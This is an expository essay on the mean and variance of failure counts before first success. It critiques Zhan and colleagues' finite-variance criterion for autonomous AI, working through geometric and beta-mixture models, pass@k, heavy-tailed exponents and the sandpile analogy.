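# Mean and variance of failure counts as a criterion for reliable autonomous performance

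## What is a failure count, and what do its mean and variance measure?

The failure count, written X, is the number of times a system working by trial and error fails before its first success. If the first attempt works, X is 0. In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed using X to decide when a machine can work without supervision. Their condition, called the finite-variance criterion here, is that the mean of X and the variance of X (the average squared distance from the mean) are both finite. They hold that a system meeting this condition can reliably find solutions to new problems, and they place such a system at the "Autonomous Level", the highest of three levels of intelligence.

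The arguments for and against it turn on some ordinary probability theory, and the first thing to settle is what exactly X counts.

### Two things called a failure count

A program that uses a language model to fix bugs might write a patch, run the tests, and try again if they fail. *The Retry Tax* (2026) studies a service of this kind, which restores the original inputs after each failure and stops either at the first verified success or at a fixed cap on attempts. The failure count, X, is the number of failed attempts before the first success. If three patches fail and the fourth passes, X is 3. If the cap is four and all four patches fail, we know only that X is at least 4 for that bug.

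"Failure count" can also mean the number of failed runs when an agent attempts the same task a fixed number of times, whatever the outcomes. Evaluations of AI agents often work this way. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a software engineering benchmark for agents that operate a computer, gave three models three attempts at each task. For two of its four domains, it reported the share of tasks each model solved zero, one, two or three times.

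X, the number of failures before the first success, can differ from the total number of failures in a set of runs. If three runs go success, failure, failure, the total is 2 but X is 0, because a user who stopped at the first success would never have seen a failure. If the order is failure, failure, success, the total is still 2 and X is also 2.

The two counts also differ in how large they can get. The number of failures in N runs cannot exceed N. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this number follows a binomial distribution. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) model repeated runs of an agent this way in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The variance is Np(1−p), which is never more than N/4. Every system therefore has a finite mean and variance for this count, so the criterion would not exclude any of them. It can exclude systems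 only when applied to X, which has no upper limit.

(A smaller trap: some textbooks count the attempt on which the first success arrives, which is X + 1. Random's *The Geometric Distribution*, a chapter of an online probability text, works through both versions. The mean shifts by one and the variance stays the same.)

### One task, with a constant chance of success

Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the attempts before it. For X to equal x, the system must fail x times in a row and then succeed, so

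P(X = x) = (1−p)^x · p.

This is the geometric distribution. There are at least k failures only if the first k attempts all fail, so P(X ≥ k) = (1−p)^k.

The mean, m, comes from looking at the first attempt. With probability p it succeeds and X is 0. Otherwise there has been one failure and the system is back where it started, with a fresh count ahead of it that has the same mean. So m = (1−p)(1 + m), which gives

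m = (1−p)/p.

The same trick works for the mean of X², call it s. After a first failure the count is one plus a fresh count, and squaring that gives s = (1−p)(1 + 2m + s), so s = m(1 + 2m). The variance is s minus m²:

variance = m + m² = m(m+1).

Since m + 1 equals 1/p, this is the usual textbook formula, (1−p)/p².

At p = 0.5, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2, and a run of ten or more failures has a probability of about one in a thousand. At p = 0.01, the mean is 99 and the variance is 9,900, so the standard deviation is about 99.5. Because the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, the mean is a poor forecast of any particular count. Half the time the system succeeds after 68 failures or fewer, and about one time in twenty it fails at least 300 times first.

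The form m(m+1) is a problem for the criterion because the mean of a geometric count determines its variance, so the variance adds no information on a single task with independent attempts. Both are finite for every p above zero, so the criterion excludes only a system that never succeeds in this case. A system that succeeds once in a million attempts has a mean of 999,999 failures and a variance of about a trillion, yet it meets the criterion.

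Evaluators can keep p constant by making every attempt start fresh. In *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, each new attempt restarts both the environment and the agent's history, and the agent gets no feedback from earlier tries. Without such a protocol, assuming a constant p is less safe. LibreTexts' *Geometric Distribution* points out that the geometric model cannot account for learning, and an agent that reads its own error messages may well improve from one attempt to the next.

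The chance of success may also fall after a failure. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models agents whose failed attempts stay in their working context and affect later ones, so the first attempt has one probability of success and all later attempts have another. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the mean failure count is exactly 1, the same as for a system that succeeds half the time on every attempt, but the variance is 18 instead of 2. The variance therefore distinguishes the two systems even on a single task, where the mean does not. The criterion still misses this difference because it considers only whether the variance is finite, which it is for both systems.

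### Many tasks

Zhan and colleagues consider a system in use, which faces a stream of different tasks. They treat the failure count X as random because it can vary widely between variants of one task, such as a mathematics problem with different numbers. Milletarì and Kundu describe the randomness in two steps. First, a task is drawn at random from the task population (the collection of tasks the system will meet, with their frequencies). Then the outcome of an attempt at that task is also random.

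With independent attempts, each task now has its own mean failure count. Write M for the average of those task means and V for their variance. Two things contribute to the variance of X over the whole population. One is the variance within each task, m(m+1), which averages out to M² + V + M. The other is the spread of the task means themselves, which is V again. Together,

variance of X = M(M+1) + 2V.

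The mean determines the first term, so only V adds new information. V measures how unevenly the failures fall across tasks. It is zero if all tasks are equally hard, in which case the variance again adds nothing to the mean. V is positive when tasks differ in difficulty, and it can be infinite if enough of them are very hard.

### How a mean can be infinite when every count is finite

The mean failure count can be infinite even if every task eventually succeeds. For example, the mean is infinite if the chance of at least k failures is 1/(k+1). Half of all tasks then have at least one failure, one in ten has at least 9, and one in a hundred has at least 99. The chance of reaching k failures approaches zero as k grows, so every task ends in success after a finite number of failures.

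The mean is the sum of P(X ≥ k) over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, because a task with seven failures is counted once for each k from 1 to 7. This sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. Doubling k only roughly halves P(X ≥ k), so each doubling adds about 0.7 to the total, however large k already is.

The average failure count over a thousand tasks is finite even when the mean of the underlying distribution is infinite. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a survey of power-law distributions, explains that in this case the averages fluctuate enormously between batches and have no upper limit, so the average from one batch is not a reliable guide to the next. An infinite variance with a finite mean is a milder condition, because the average settles down as data accumulate, although the measured variance keeps jumping whenever a new extreme count turns up.

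The example has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of very large values falls only as a power of the value. When P(X ≥ x) falls like x^(−α), α is called the tail exponent. The mean is finite when α is above 1, and the variance is finite when α is above 2. The variance needs a thinner tail because it depends on the mean of X², and the sum for that mean multiplies P(X ≥ k) by 2k − 1, which grows with k. The table shows this for populations in which P(X ≥ k) is exactly 1/(k+1)^α.

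| Tail exponent α | Solved at first attempt | 9 or more failures | 99 or more failures | Mean of X | Variance of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 75% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.645 | infinite |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.202 | 0.643 |

A geometric count has no tail exponent because its tail probability shrinks by the same factor with each further failure, which is eventually faster than any power law. All its moments are therefore finite.

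Zhan and colleagues work with the probability of each exact count, P(X = x), rather than the probability of reaching x, P(X ≥ x). The probability of an exact count is the difference between two neighbouring tail values, P(X ≥ x) − P(X ≥ x+1), and it falls one power faster than the tail, like x^(−(α+1)), where α is the tail exponent. *Relationship between exponent of power-law distributions and exponent of cumulative distributions* (2010) derives the same rule for continuous quantities. The exponent Zhan and colleagues use, the decay rate, is therefore the tail exponent plus 1, although they also write it as α. The mean is finite only when the decay rate is above 2, and the variance only when it is above 3. The corresponding thresholds for the tail exponent are 1 and 2. For example, a decay rate of 2.5 is a tail exponent of 1.5, which gives a finite mean and an infinite variance.

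### pass@k

AI researchers already report something very close to the distribution of X, under the name pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. But "at least one of the first k attempts succeeds" is just another way of saying "fewer than k failures before the first success", so

pass@k = P(X < k).

For a single task with independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k, the form that *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses. With p = 0.5, pass@4 is about 94%. With p = 0.01, pass@4 is about 4% and pass@100 is only 63%.

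*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits pass@k to Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex, a code-writing model, and describes how they estimate it. They make n independent attempts at a task, count the successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. For example, ten attempts with three successes form 45 possible pairs. Both attempts failed in 21 of those pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%.

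This connects the two kinds of failure count, since a fixed set of runs gives some information about X. But *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when k is larger than the number of runs, n. Three runs per task therefore give unbiased estimates only up to pass@3, but whether a variance is finite depends on what happens at very large k.

The mean and variance both summarise the whole pass@k curve. Since 1 − pass@k is P(X ≥ k), the mean of X is the sum of the curve's shortfalls from 100% over every k. The variance depends on the same shortfalls, with more weight on those at larger k. If the system can never solve some share of its tasks, the curve levels off below 100% and the mean is infinite. If the curve does approach 100%, the mean and variance depend on how quickly it does so.

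But a system can converge quickly at very large k and still perform very badly at any k that a user would pay for. A system with p = 0.01 on every task fails 99 times on average before its first success, yet it meets the criterion. The system in the table's middle row solves three tasks in four at the first attempt and averages fewer than one failure per task, but does not meet it. Zhan and colleagues would still keep that second system under supervision because its number of failures varies so much from task to task. Does knowing that the variance is finite justify trusting a system in a way that knowing the mean does not?

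## What does the finite-variance criterion claim, and what evidence was given for it?

Zhan and colleagues claim that a system can in principle solve a kind of task if its failure count has a finite mean, and can do so without supervision if the variance is also finite. They call their test the Survival Game or, in one version of the paper, the Intelligence Test. Their argument starts from natural selection, and their evidence is a set of measurements on image classifiers, search engines, recommenders and language models.

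### From natural selection to three levels

In the Survival Game, the members of a species enter a room one at a time, and each faces a critical question. A member that answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes if at least one member answers correctly and survives. This means that the species passes when X, the number of failures before the first success, is smaller than N, the number of members. Zhan and colleagues see human history as a series of such games, with fire and tools as the answer to predators and farming as the answer to famine.

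Zhan and colleagues turned the game into a test for any system on any task by making X a random variable and removing N. They removed N because the outcome of the game depends heavily on it, since a larger population has more attempts, and because researchers would disagree about the right N for a task such as writing code. With no limit on attempts, they judge a system by the whole distribution of X. N was in effect an attempt budget (the largest number of attempts anyone will make at a task), and the mean or variance of X can be infinite only without such a budget.

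Zhan and colleagues assign a system to one of three levels based on the distribution of its failure count. At the Limited Level, the mean and variance are both infinite, and they compare the system to someone blindly trying every possible answer. At the Capable Level, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. At the Autonomous Level, both are finite. They suggest that an artificial general intelligence should reach the Autonomous Level in at least every basic human task.

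They argue that a finite variance removes the need for supervision partly because it makes the system predictable. At the Capable Level, nobody can tell when the system will get stuck, so a person has to stand by. At the Autonomous Level, they say, the system finds solutions steadily, after a few attempts and at an affordable cost. But meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee few attempts or an affordable cost, since a system with a 1% chance of success on every attempt also meets it.

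The rest of the argument is about learning. A system that finds correct solutions on its own can train on them, as in reinforcement learning, where a system explores and receives a reward when it succeeds. It then needs no "supervision" in the narrow sense of someone supplying the answers. Supervision can also mean watching an agent in case it deletes a customer's database, which doesn't involve supplying answers. Even when nobody supplies the answers, something has to recognise a correct solution. In the Survival Game, the room does this by making the wrong individuals vanish.

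### How they counted failures

Zhan and colleagues counted failures from ranked lists of candidate answers, without having any system make repeated attempts. This shortcut works for any system that scores a list of candidates. An image classifier scores every class, a search engine every document, a recommender every product and a language model every word in its vocabulary. They sorted the candidates from the highest score to the lowest and treated the list as the order in which the system would try them. The failure count, X, is the number of candidates ranked above the reference answer, the one they took as correct. If the right document comes fourth in the search results, X is 3.

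For longer answers, such as a mathematical proof or an article, they gave the language model the question and the first n words of a human-written answer, then ranked the model's candidates for the next word. X is the number of words that the model scored above the one the human wrote. Suppose a proof reads "the two angles are therefore equal", and for the last word the model ranks "congruent" first, "identical" second and "equal" third. X is then 2, although a reader might accept any of the three. In the writing tests, they used only positions with a long stretch of text before them, such as 1,000 words or more.

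Counting failures down a ranked list can understate how often repeated attempts fail, because a language model that draws a fresh answer each time can repeat a wrong answer, while a system working down a list never does. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right answer 0.1, the right answer is second on the list and the ranked count is 1 failure, but repeated draws fail 9 times on average before succeeding. Repeated draws never average fewer failures than the ranked count, which is r − 1 for a right answer at position r. The answers above it are at least as likely, so its probability is at most 1/r, and repeated draws average at least r − 1 failures.

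To determine levels from the failure counts, Zhan and colleagues plotted how often each count occurred, using logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law is a straight line on such a plot, and its slope gives the decay rate. They compared the plotted points with lines for decay rates of 2 and 3, the borders between the three levels.

| Area | What they tested | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
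| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | A linear classifier, a simple neural network and a convolutional network | Limited, Capable and close to Autonomous, in that order |
| Vision | Image classification, and matching images with text | Limited, with decay rates of about 1.7 or less in the matching tests |
| Search | Wikipedia titles, web queries in English and Chinese, financial questions, duplicate questions | Limited, and close to Capable only on Wikipedia titles |
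| Recommendation | Skincare products, films, games, books, music and places | Limited, with decay rates below 1 |
| Coding | Three sets of beginner-level programming problems | Limited, approaching Capable |
| Mathematics | School problems and competition problems | Limited: far from Capable on school problems, approaching it on competition problems |
| Question answering | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and short factual questions | Limited, with decay rates below 1 on MMLU-Pro |
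| Writing | Encyclopedia articles, patents, papers, laws and other texts, and web pages in nine languages | Limited |

The digit test was a check on the method. A convolutional network detects local features of an image, such as edges, while the other two classifiers flatten the image into a list of numbers. Zhan and colleagues take the ranking of the three classifiers as evidence that a system reaches a higher level when it models its task better. But ranking them by accuracy gives the same order, so the test gives no reason to prefer failure counts.

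In most of the other areas, larger models had higher decay rates, though each step up in size brought a smaller gain. Zhan and colleagues draw strong practical conclusions from the Limited results. They write that a person who doesn't find the right document at the top of the search results would, "in statistical terms", have to read infinitely many irrelevant ones. They also write that human supervision is still essential for code, where the language models came closest to the Capable Level.

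Zhan and colleagues also see support in how engineers train AI systems. Reinforcement learning requires more resources the more often a system fails, so they consider it infeasible at the Limited Level. They argue that it worked for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, because models were approaching the Capable Level in mathematics and code. But their evidence for this in mathematics comes from a test of predicting the next word of competition solutions. DeepSeek's training rewarded correct final answers, and when they ranked final answers to school problems, models were far from the Capable Level. Their explanation therefore depends on which of the two mathematics results one uses.

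### Does the rank of a reference answer measure failure?

A task may have many correct answers, and the reference is only one of them. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this and bridge the gap with what they call the Scale-Invariance Assumption. It holds that the number of failures before any correct answer follows a power law, and that this number is proportional to the number of failures before the reference answer. If so, the two counts have the same decay rate, because multiplying a quantity by a constant k only multiplies a power law by another constant:

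P(kX = x) = C(x/k)^(−α) = Ck^α · x^(−α).

Here α is the decay rate. The algebra is sound, but Zhan and colleagues say they have not yet verified the proportionality. It would fail, for example, for a system that always writes a valid proof at the first attempt but seldom writes the textbook proof. That system has zero failures on every task, yet its count for the textbook proof could have any distribution. Proportionality is least plausible for tasks with many good answers, such as writing.

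Without the assumption, the ranking method could in principle show that a system had reached the Autonomous Level, but it could not show that a system is stuck at the Limited Level, which is the result in almost every row of the table. The reference is itself a correct answer, so a system working down a list of complete answers finds some correct answer no later than it finds the reference. A finite variance for the reference count would therefore guarantee a finite variance for the real count, but an infinite variance for the reference count would not show whether the real count's variance is finite.

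For longer answers, even the one-way guarantee fails, because failures are counted at each word rather than over complete answers. The model always continues from the human's text, never from its own earlier mistakes. If it ranked the human's word first 99% of the time, independently at each word, most counts would be zero, but its chance of reproducing a 500-word solution by always choosing its first-ranked word would be about 0.7%. The word-by-word counts are also little evidence of whether a solution in the model's own words would have been right.

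The models did worse on school arithmetic than on competition mathematics, an odd result that probably arose because the two tests asked for different things. On the school problems, the model had to give the final number straight after the question, with no room for working. On the competition problems, it received part of a human's solution and had to guess the next word, and many words in a worked solution follow from the line above. Zhan and colleagues conclude that current models "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction" and that this reflects a significant difference between AI and human intelligence, but a school pupil tested the same way might well also do worse on the arithmetic.

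Next-word ranks can also follow a power law for a reason unrelated to failure. A language model gives every candidate word a probability. If these probabilities are accurate on average, so that words given a 1% chance turn up 1% of the time, then the share of cases in which the human's word is ranked r-th equals the average probability the model gives its r-th word. The distribution of failure counts therefore has the same shape as the model's own probabilities, averaged at each rank.

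Those probabilities fall roughly as a power of rank. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) derives this from the raw scores behind them. Among a model's leading candidates, the scores fall in proportion to the logarithm of the rank, and the model exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, which gives a power law. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) measured the exponent for Meta's Llama 3.1 on randomly chosen Wikipedia articles and found values clustered around 1.8. Since 1.8 is below 2, a model with accurate probabilities of that shape would be at the Limited Level. That placement would reflect the many ways people can continue a sentence, and greater skill at writing would not change it.

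People would probably do no better. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared the two on web text. Humans were consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large, both at guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) and at assigning it a probability. Neither measure is a decay rate, but people who predict less well than a small model seem unlikely to reach the Autonomous Level. Zhan and colleagues accept that humans may fall short of it on some tasks, but on the writing test this would mean that competent writers need supervision because they fail to predict one another's words.

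### Ten possible answers and an infinite count

Every list of candidates in these experiments was finite, so every system had a finite mean and variance and met the criterion, taken literally. The problem is clearest on MNIST, which has ten digits, and MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The failure count there cannot exceed 9, and its variance cannot exceed 20.25, whatever the system does. Putting the ten options in random order gives a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 8.25.

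Zhan and colleagues reply with what they call the Infinity Assumption, that a failure count approaches infinity when it approaches the number of attempts needed to blindly try every possibility. Their example is a monkey typing at random until it produces the works of Shakespeare. The number of possible texts is finite, so the monkey would eventually succeed, but only after far more attempts than any reasonable resources would allow. They treat such a count as infinite, just as people who measure objects on Earth treat the Sun as infinitely far away and its rays as parallel.

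The reply is reasonable for the monkey, and perhaps for a search engine with ten million documents, but it fails when there are only ten options and trying everything means nine failures. As the assumption is worded, nine failures on MMLU-Pro are effectively infinite, while nine thousand failures among ten million documents are finite because they are a tiny fraction of the whole. The number of failures involved in trying everything is different from the number a user can tolerate. The two seem interchangeable in the monkey's case only because the first is so much larger than the second. If "infinite" means more failures than a user can tolerate, someone has to set that limit, which brings back the N that Zhan and colleagues had removed.

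The borders at 2 and 3 are also no longer special when the list is finite. Suppose there are 100,000 candidates and the chance of finding the answer at position r falls as an exact power of r. The mean failure count then falls smoothly across the border at 2, from about 11.7 at a decay rate of 1.9 to 6.4 at 2 and 3.8 at 2.1.

The decay exponents below 1, for recommendation and MMLU-Pro, make sense only as slopes across a finite list. If the counts had no upper limit, probabilities that fall this slowly would add up to infinity, but the probabilities of any distribution must add up to 1.

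### From a hundred failures to 10^26 parameters

For their forecast, Zhan and colleagues used a fitted number instead of the visual comparison. On the writing tests, the plotted points curve downward for counts below 10, lie close to a straight line from 10 to 100, and scatter above 100. The researchers fitted a power law to the middle range and used its exponent as the decay rate. The fits were nearly perfect across several kinds of text and across models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

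The near-perfect fit is evidence about counts between 10 and 100, but the criterion depends on much higher counts, where limited data are least informative. A slope measured in the middle of a distribution may not continue further out. For example, in the Llama 3.1 measurements from *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, the probabilities drop towards zero very quickly past rank 100,000.

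Next they plotted the decay rate against model size for the Qwen2.5 family, again with logarithmic scales, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a decay rate of 3. For mathematics, law and coding, the line reached 3 at about 10^18 parameters. For factual question answering, patents, and medical and academic papers, it reached 3 at about 10^21, and for general English web text at about 10^26. To convert sizes into dates, they assumed that the largest trainable model in 2025 had a trillion (10^12) parameters and that this size would double every 18 months, following Moore's law. Going from 10^12 to 10^18 takes about 20 doublings, or 30 years. The same calculation gives about 45 years for 10^21, though they say about 40, and 70 years for 10^26. They calculated that just loading a model with 10^26 parameters would take 5 × 10^15 Nvidia H100 processors, worth 40 million times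 as much as Apple.

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The Qwen models span just over two powers of ten in size, and the largest is another 15 powers of ten below 10^26. Small errors in the slope therefore change the estimate greatly. If the line rose 10% less steeply beyond the 72-billion-parameter model, the estimate would be nearly 10^28 instead of 10^26, and if it rose 10% more steeply, the estimate would be below 10^25.

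The points do not lie on a straight line in every task, either, though they came closest in coding and factual question answering. In the other tasks the curve bent downward as models grew, and Zhan and colleagues write that a straight line could then seriously overestimate larger models. They kept the straight line on the optimistic assumption that better training methods would bring large models back up to it. More recent models tended to do better, which gives that assumption some support. But it also means that decay rates can improve without more parameters, so model size alone is a poor basis for predicting a date.

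For general text, the Autonomous Level may be unreachable. Even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several good words a writer will choose, so the text itself limits how high the decay rate can go. If that limit is below 3 for English web pages, no number of parameters will reach the Autonomous Level on this test, even though a straight-line extrapolation would still cross 3.

By November 2026, AI agents were completing long technical projects with models that must be far smaller than 10^18 parameters, since by the same arithmetic a model that size would need fifty million H100s just to load. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that more than 1,000 agents using Anthropic's Fable 5.2 wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced a working operating system. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and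 Mythos 5.2*, 1,000 agents also put an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a broader benchmark from real freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. These results don't measure Fable 5.2's decay rate, and a system that falls short on more than half of its projects still needs someone to check them. But Zhan and colleagues had put dependable trial and error in coding and mathematics about 30 years away, and the next-word ranks from 2025 did little to predict what agents would complete on their own a year later.

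### The sandpile explanation

Zhan and colleagues also wanted to explain why failure counts follow a power law and why larger models do better. They turned to self-organised criticality, an idea from physics about systems that settle on their own into a state where a tiny disturbance can have large effects. The classic example is the sandpile model that Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. Grains land one at a time on the sites of a grid. When a site holds too many, it topples and passes grains to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. Most of these avalanches are small, but a few sweep across the grid, and their sizes roughly follow a power law.

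They argue that human tasks are critical in a similar way, because a slight change in the question can completely change the correct answer. For example, a material stops superconducting when its temperature rises past a threshold, and a small difference in a suspect's behaviour can separate premeditated murder from manslaughter. In their model, the sites are concepts, an added grain is a small change to the question, and the size of the avalanche is how far the correct answer moves. A system that understood the task would go straight to the new answer, but an AI system that has memorised answers to similar questions starts from one of those and searches outward, so its failures increase with that distance.

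Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the paper's examples, fits this badly. It states that x^n + y^n = z^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers for any n above 2. Raising n from 3 to 4 or 400 changes how hard the proof is to find, but the equation still has no solutions.

The main evidence for the sandpile account is that the failure counts, like simulated avalanches in two, three and four dimensions, gave roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales. Many unrelated processes also produce such lines, including a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and a language model's falling probabilities are enough to produce them in the writing tests. Showing that failures come from searching outward from memorised answers would require measuring how far apart the answers are and checking whether failures increase with that distance.

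Zhan and colleagues' explanation of scaling is easier to check, because physicists had already studied how a sandpile's exponents depend on its dimension. They compare enlarging a model to adding dimensions to the grid, which gives each site more neighbours and raises the exponent of the power law, just as extra parameters raise the decay rate. But the exponent stops rising at four dimensions. Lübeck and Usadel (1997), in *The Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld sandpile model around the upper critical dimension*, give values for avalanche size of about 1.29 in two dimensions, 4/3 in three, and 3/2 in four, five and six. *Sandpile models* (2014), a mathematical review, also gives four as the conjectured dimension above which the exponents no longer change. Zhan and colleagues simulated grids only up to four dimensions, so their simulations did not cover the range where the exponent stays constant.

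Zhan and colleagues measured decay rates of about 1.7 in vision, found coding models close to 2, and forecast that a large enough model would reach 3. The forecast and some of their own measurements are incompatible with the sandpile account. If larger models improved as sandpiles do, their decay rates would never pass 1.5, and every system would stay at the Limited Level whatever its size.

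## Why can failure counts have heavy tails?

A mixture of easy and hard tasks is a simpler mechanism than a sandpile, and it can produce a heavy tail even when every attempt is independent of the attempts before it.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a coding agent 250 times on each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. The agent solved 15.9% of the issues with one run each, and 56% at least once in 250 runs. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each run, the chance of 250 failures in a row would be 0.841^250, or less than one in a billion billion. The agent should then have solved every issue at least once, but it left 44% unsolved.

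Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the chance of at least k failures, averaged over many tasks, often falls only as a power of k. This happens even though the chance on any one task is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially in k.

### From exponentials to a power law

A task with success probability p per attempt has almost certainly been solved after k attempts if p is well above 1/k, and probably hasn't if p is well below 1/k. The share of tasks still unsolved is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/k, so does the chance of k failures.

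To get the exponent, suppose that near p = 0 the density of tasks (how thickly they lie around each value of p) behaves like c·p^(a−1), where a and c are positive constants. For small p, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so averaging over tasks gives

P(X ≥ k) ≈ ∫ c·p^(a−1)·e^(−pk) dp.

Now substitute z = pk. This takes a factor of k^(−a) out of the integral:

P(X ≥ k) ≈ c·k^(−a) ∫ z^(a−1)·e^(−z) dz = c·Γ(a)·k^(−a).

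The remaining integral is the gamma function, Γ(a), which is constant for a given a, so the tail exponent is a. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) give essentially this derivation in *More Bang for the Buck*.

The simplest case is a = 1, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then P(X ≥ k) is exactly 1/(k+1), which is the earlier example of a count with an infinite mean. This population doesn't look extreme, since only one task in a hundred has a success probability below 1%.

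By the same derivation, whether the variance is finite depends on how rare the hardest tasks are, not on the system's performance on easy and middling tasks. The share of tasks with p below a small value ε is proportional to ε^a. A finite mean requires a above 1, so halving ε must cut the share by more than half. A finite variance requires a above 2, so halving ε must cut the share by more than three-quarters. For example, for the variance to be finite, tasks with p below 0.1% must be more than 100 times rarer than tasks with p below 1%, and the share must keep falling by more than a factor of 100 with each further tenfold drop in p.

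### Three populations with the same average success

A beta distribution is a convenient model for p. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)·(1−p)^(b−1), where a controls the shape near p = 0 (the hard end) and b controls it near p = 1 (the easy end). Near zero the density behaves like p^(a−1), so the tail exponent is again a.

The mean failure count is the average of (1−p)/p over the population. Dividing the density by p lowers a by 1, and multiplying it by 1−p raises b by 1, so the average is a ratio of two beta functions (the constants that make each density add up to 1):

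mean of X = B(a−1, b+1)/B(a, b) = b/(a−1), for a above 1.

The same method applied to X² gives

variance of X = ab(a+b−1)/((a−2)(a−1)²), for a above 2.

The table compares three populations with a equal to b, which makes the average success probability exactly 50% in each.

| Distribution of p | 10 or more failures | 100 or more | 1,000 or more | Mean of X | Variance of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
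| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 6 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 56 | infinite | infinite |
| Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 1 in 18 | 1 in 455 | 1 in 14,000 | 3 | infinite |
| Beta(2.5, 2.5) | 1 in 35 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1.67 | 22.2 |

A benchmark that reports only first-attempt accuracy would give all three systems the same score, but Zhan and colleagues would put them at the Limited, Capable and Autonomous Levels respectively.

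A system with the same mean as the one in the bottom row, but with equally hard tasks, would have a variance of only 4.4. The other 17.8 of the bottom row's variance comes from differences in difficulty between tasks (the 2V term in the earlier formula). In the middle row that term is infinite, although the mean is only 3.

Meir and colleagues give a formula that helps explain the slow decline. In a beta population, a task that has already failed n times succeeds on the next attempt with probability a/(a+b+n). For Beta(0.5, 0.5), this probability starts at 50% and falls to about 0.5% after 100 failures. Each task stays equally hard, but the easy ones drop out as they are solved, so a task that has failed 100 times is very likely one of the hard ones. The chance of success on the next attempt would stay constant for a single task with a fixed p, but in the mixture it shrinks roughly like a/n.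 The share of unsolved tasks therefore follows a power law, in which each doubling of n divides the share by about 2^a, whatever n is.

### The exponents in real data

Brown and colleagues also sampled up to 10,000 independent answers to each problem in several mathematics and coding tests. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, the small language model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000. If all the problems had been equally hard, 10,000 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. They found that the logarithm of pass@k often followed a power law in k, although some curves fitted poorly, especially in a test of formal proofs.

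Schaeffer and colleagues took the MATH data for seven Pythia models and looked at each problem separately. The failures on each problem did fall exponentially, as the theory predicts, while the average followed a power law. They then proved two theorems that link the average to the distribution of p:

- If the density of p behaves like C·p^(a−1) near zero, then −log(pass@k) approaches C·Γ(a)·k^(−a) for large k.
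- If −log(pass@k) falls like k^(−a) for large k, then the density of p must behave like p^(a−1) near zero, under mild regularity assumptions.

When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is approximately 1 − pass@k, which is P(X ≥ k), so both theorems describe the tail of the failure count. The converse implies that, with independent attempts and a fixed p for each task, a power law must come from very hard tasks. Any account of the power law's origin, including the sandpile account, must therefore explain why difficulty is distributed that way.

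The fitted exponents ranged from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 0.370 for the largest (12 billion). These are well below 1, so each model would have an infinite mean failure count if the fitted curves continued forever. Halving the share of unsolved problems eventually takes about 6.5 times as many attempts at an exponent of 0.370, and about 36 times as many at 0.194.

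The smallest model's fitted curve reaches only about 26% of problems solved after 10,000 attempts. At that point −log(pass@k) is about 1.34 but the share of unsolved problems is about 0.74, so the curve's exponent is not yet the tail exponent of X. The largest model's curve reaches about 87%, where −log(pass@k) and the unsolved share nearly agree.

Earlier work had already found exponents below 1 in the same data. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) modeled each task's failure probability as a draw from a beta distribution and fitted the resulting pass@k formula to the curves from Brown and colleagues. The typical tail exponent was about 0.35. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also assumes beta-distributed failure probabilities. Meir and colleagues cite Levi's fits as evidence that an infinite mean is the more common case, and they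 add exponents of their own, 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 0.12 for the coding agent on SWE-bench Lite.

All of these models are weak by 2026 standards. When Meir and colleagues tried two stronger models on HumanEval, the models solved almost every problem within a few rounds, which left too few failures to fit an exponent. So the evidence for exponents below 1 comes from models working on problems that were hard for them, and we can't infer from it what a frontier model's exponent would be on the work people now give it.

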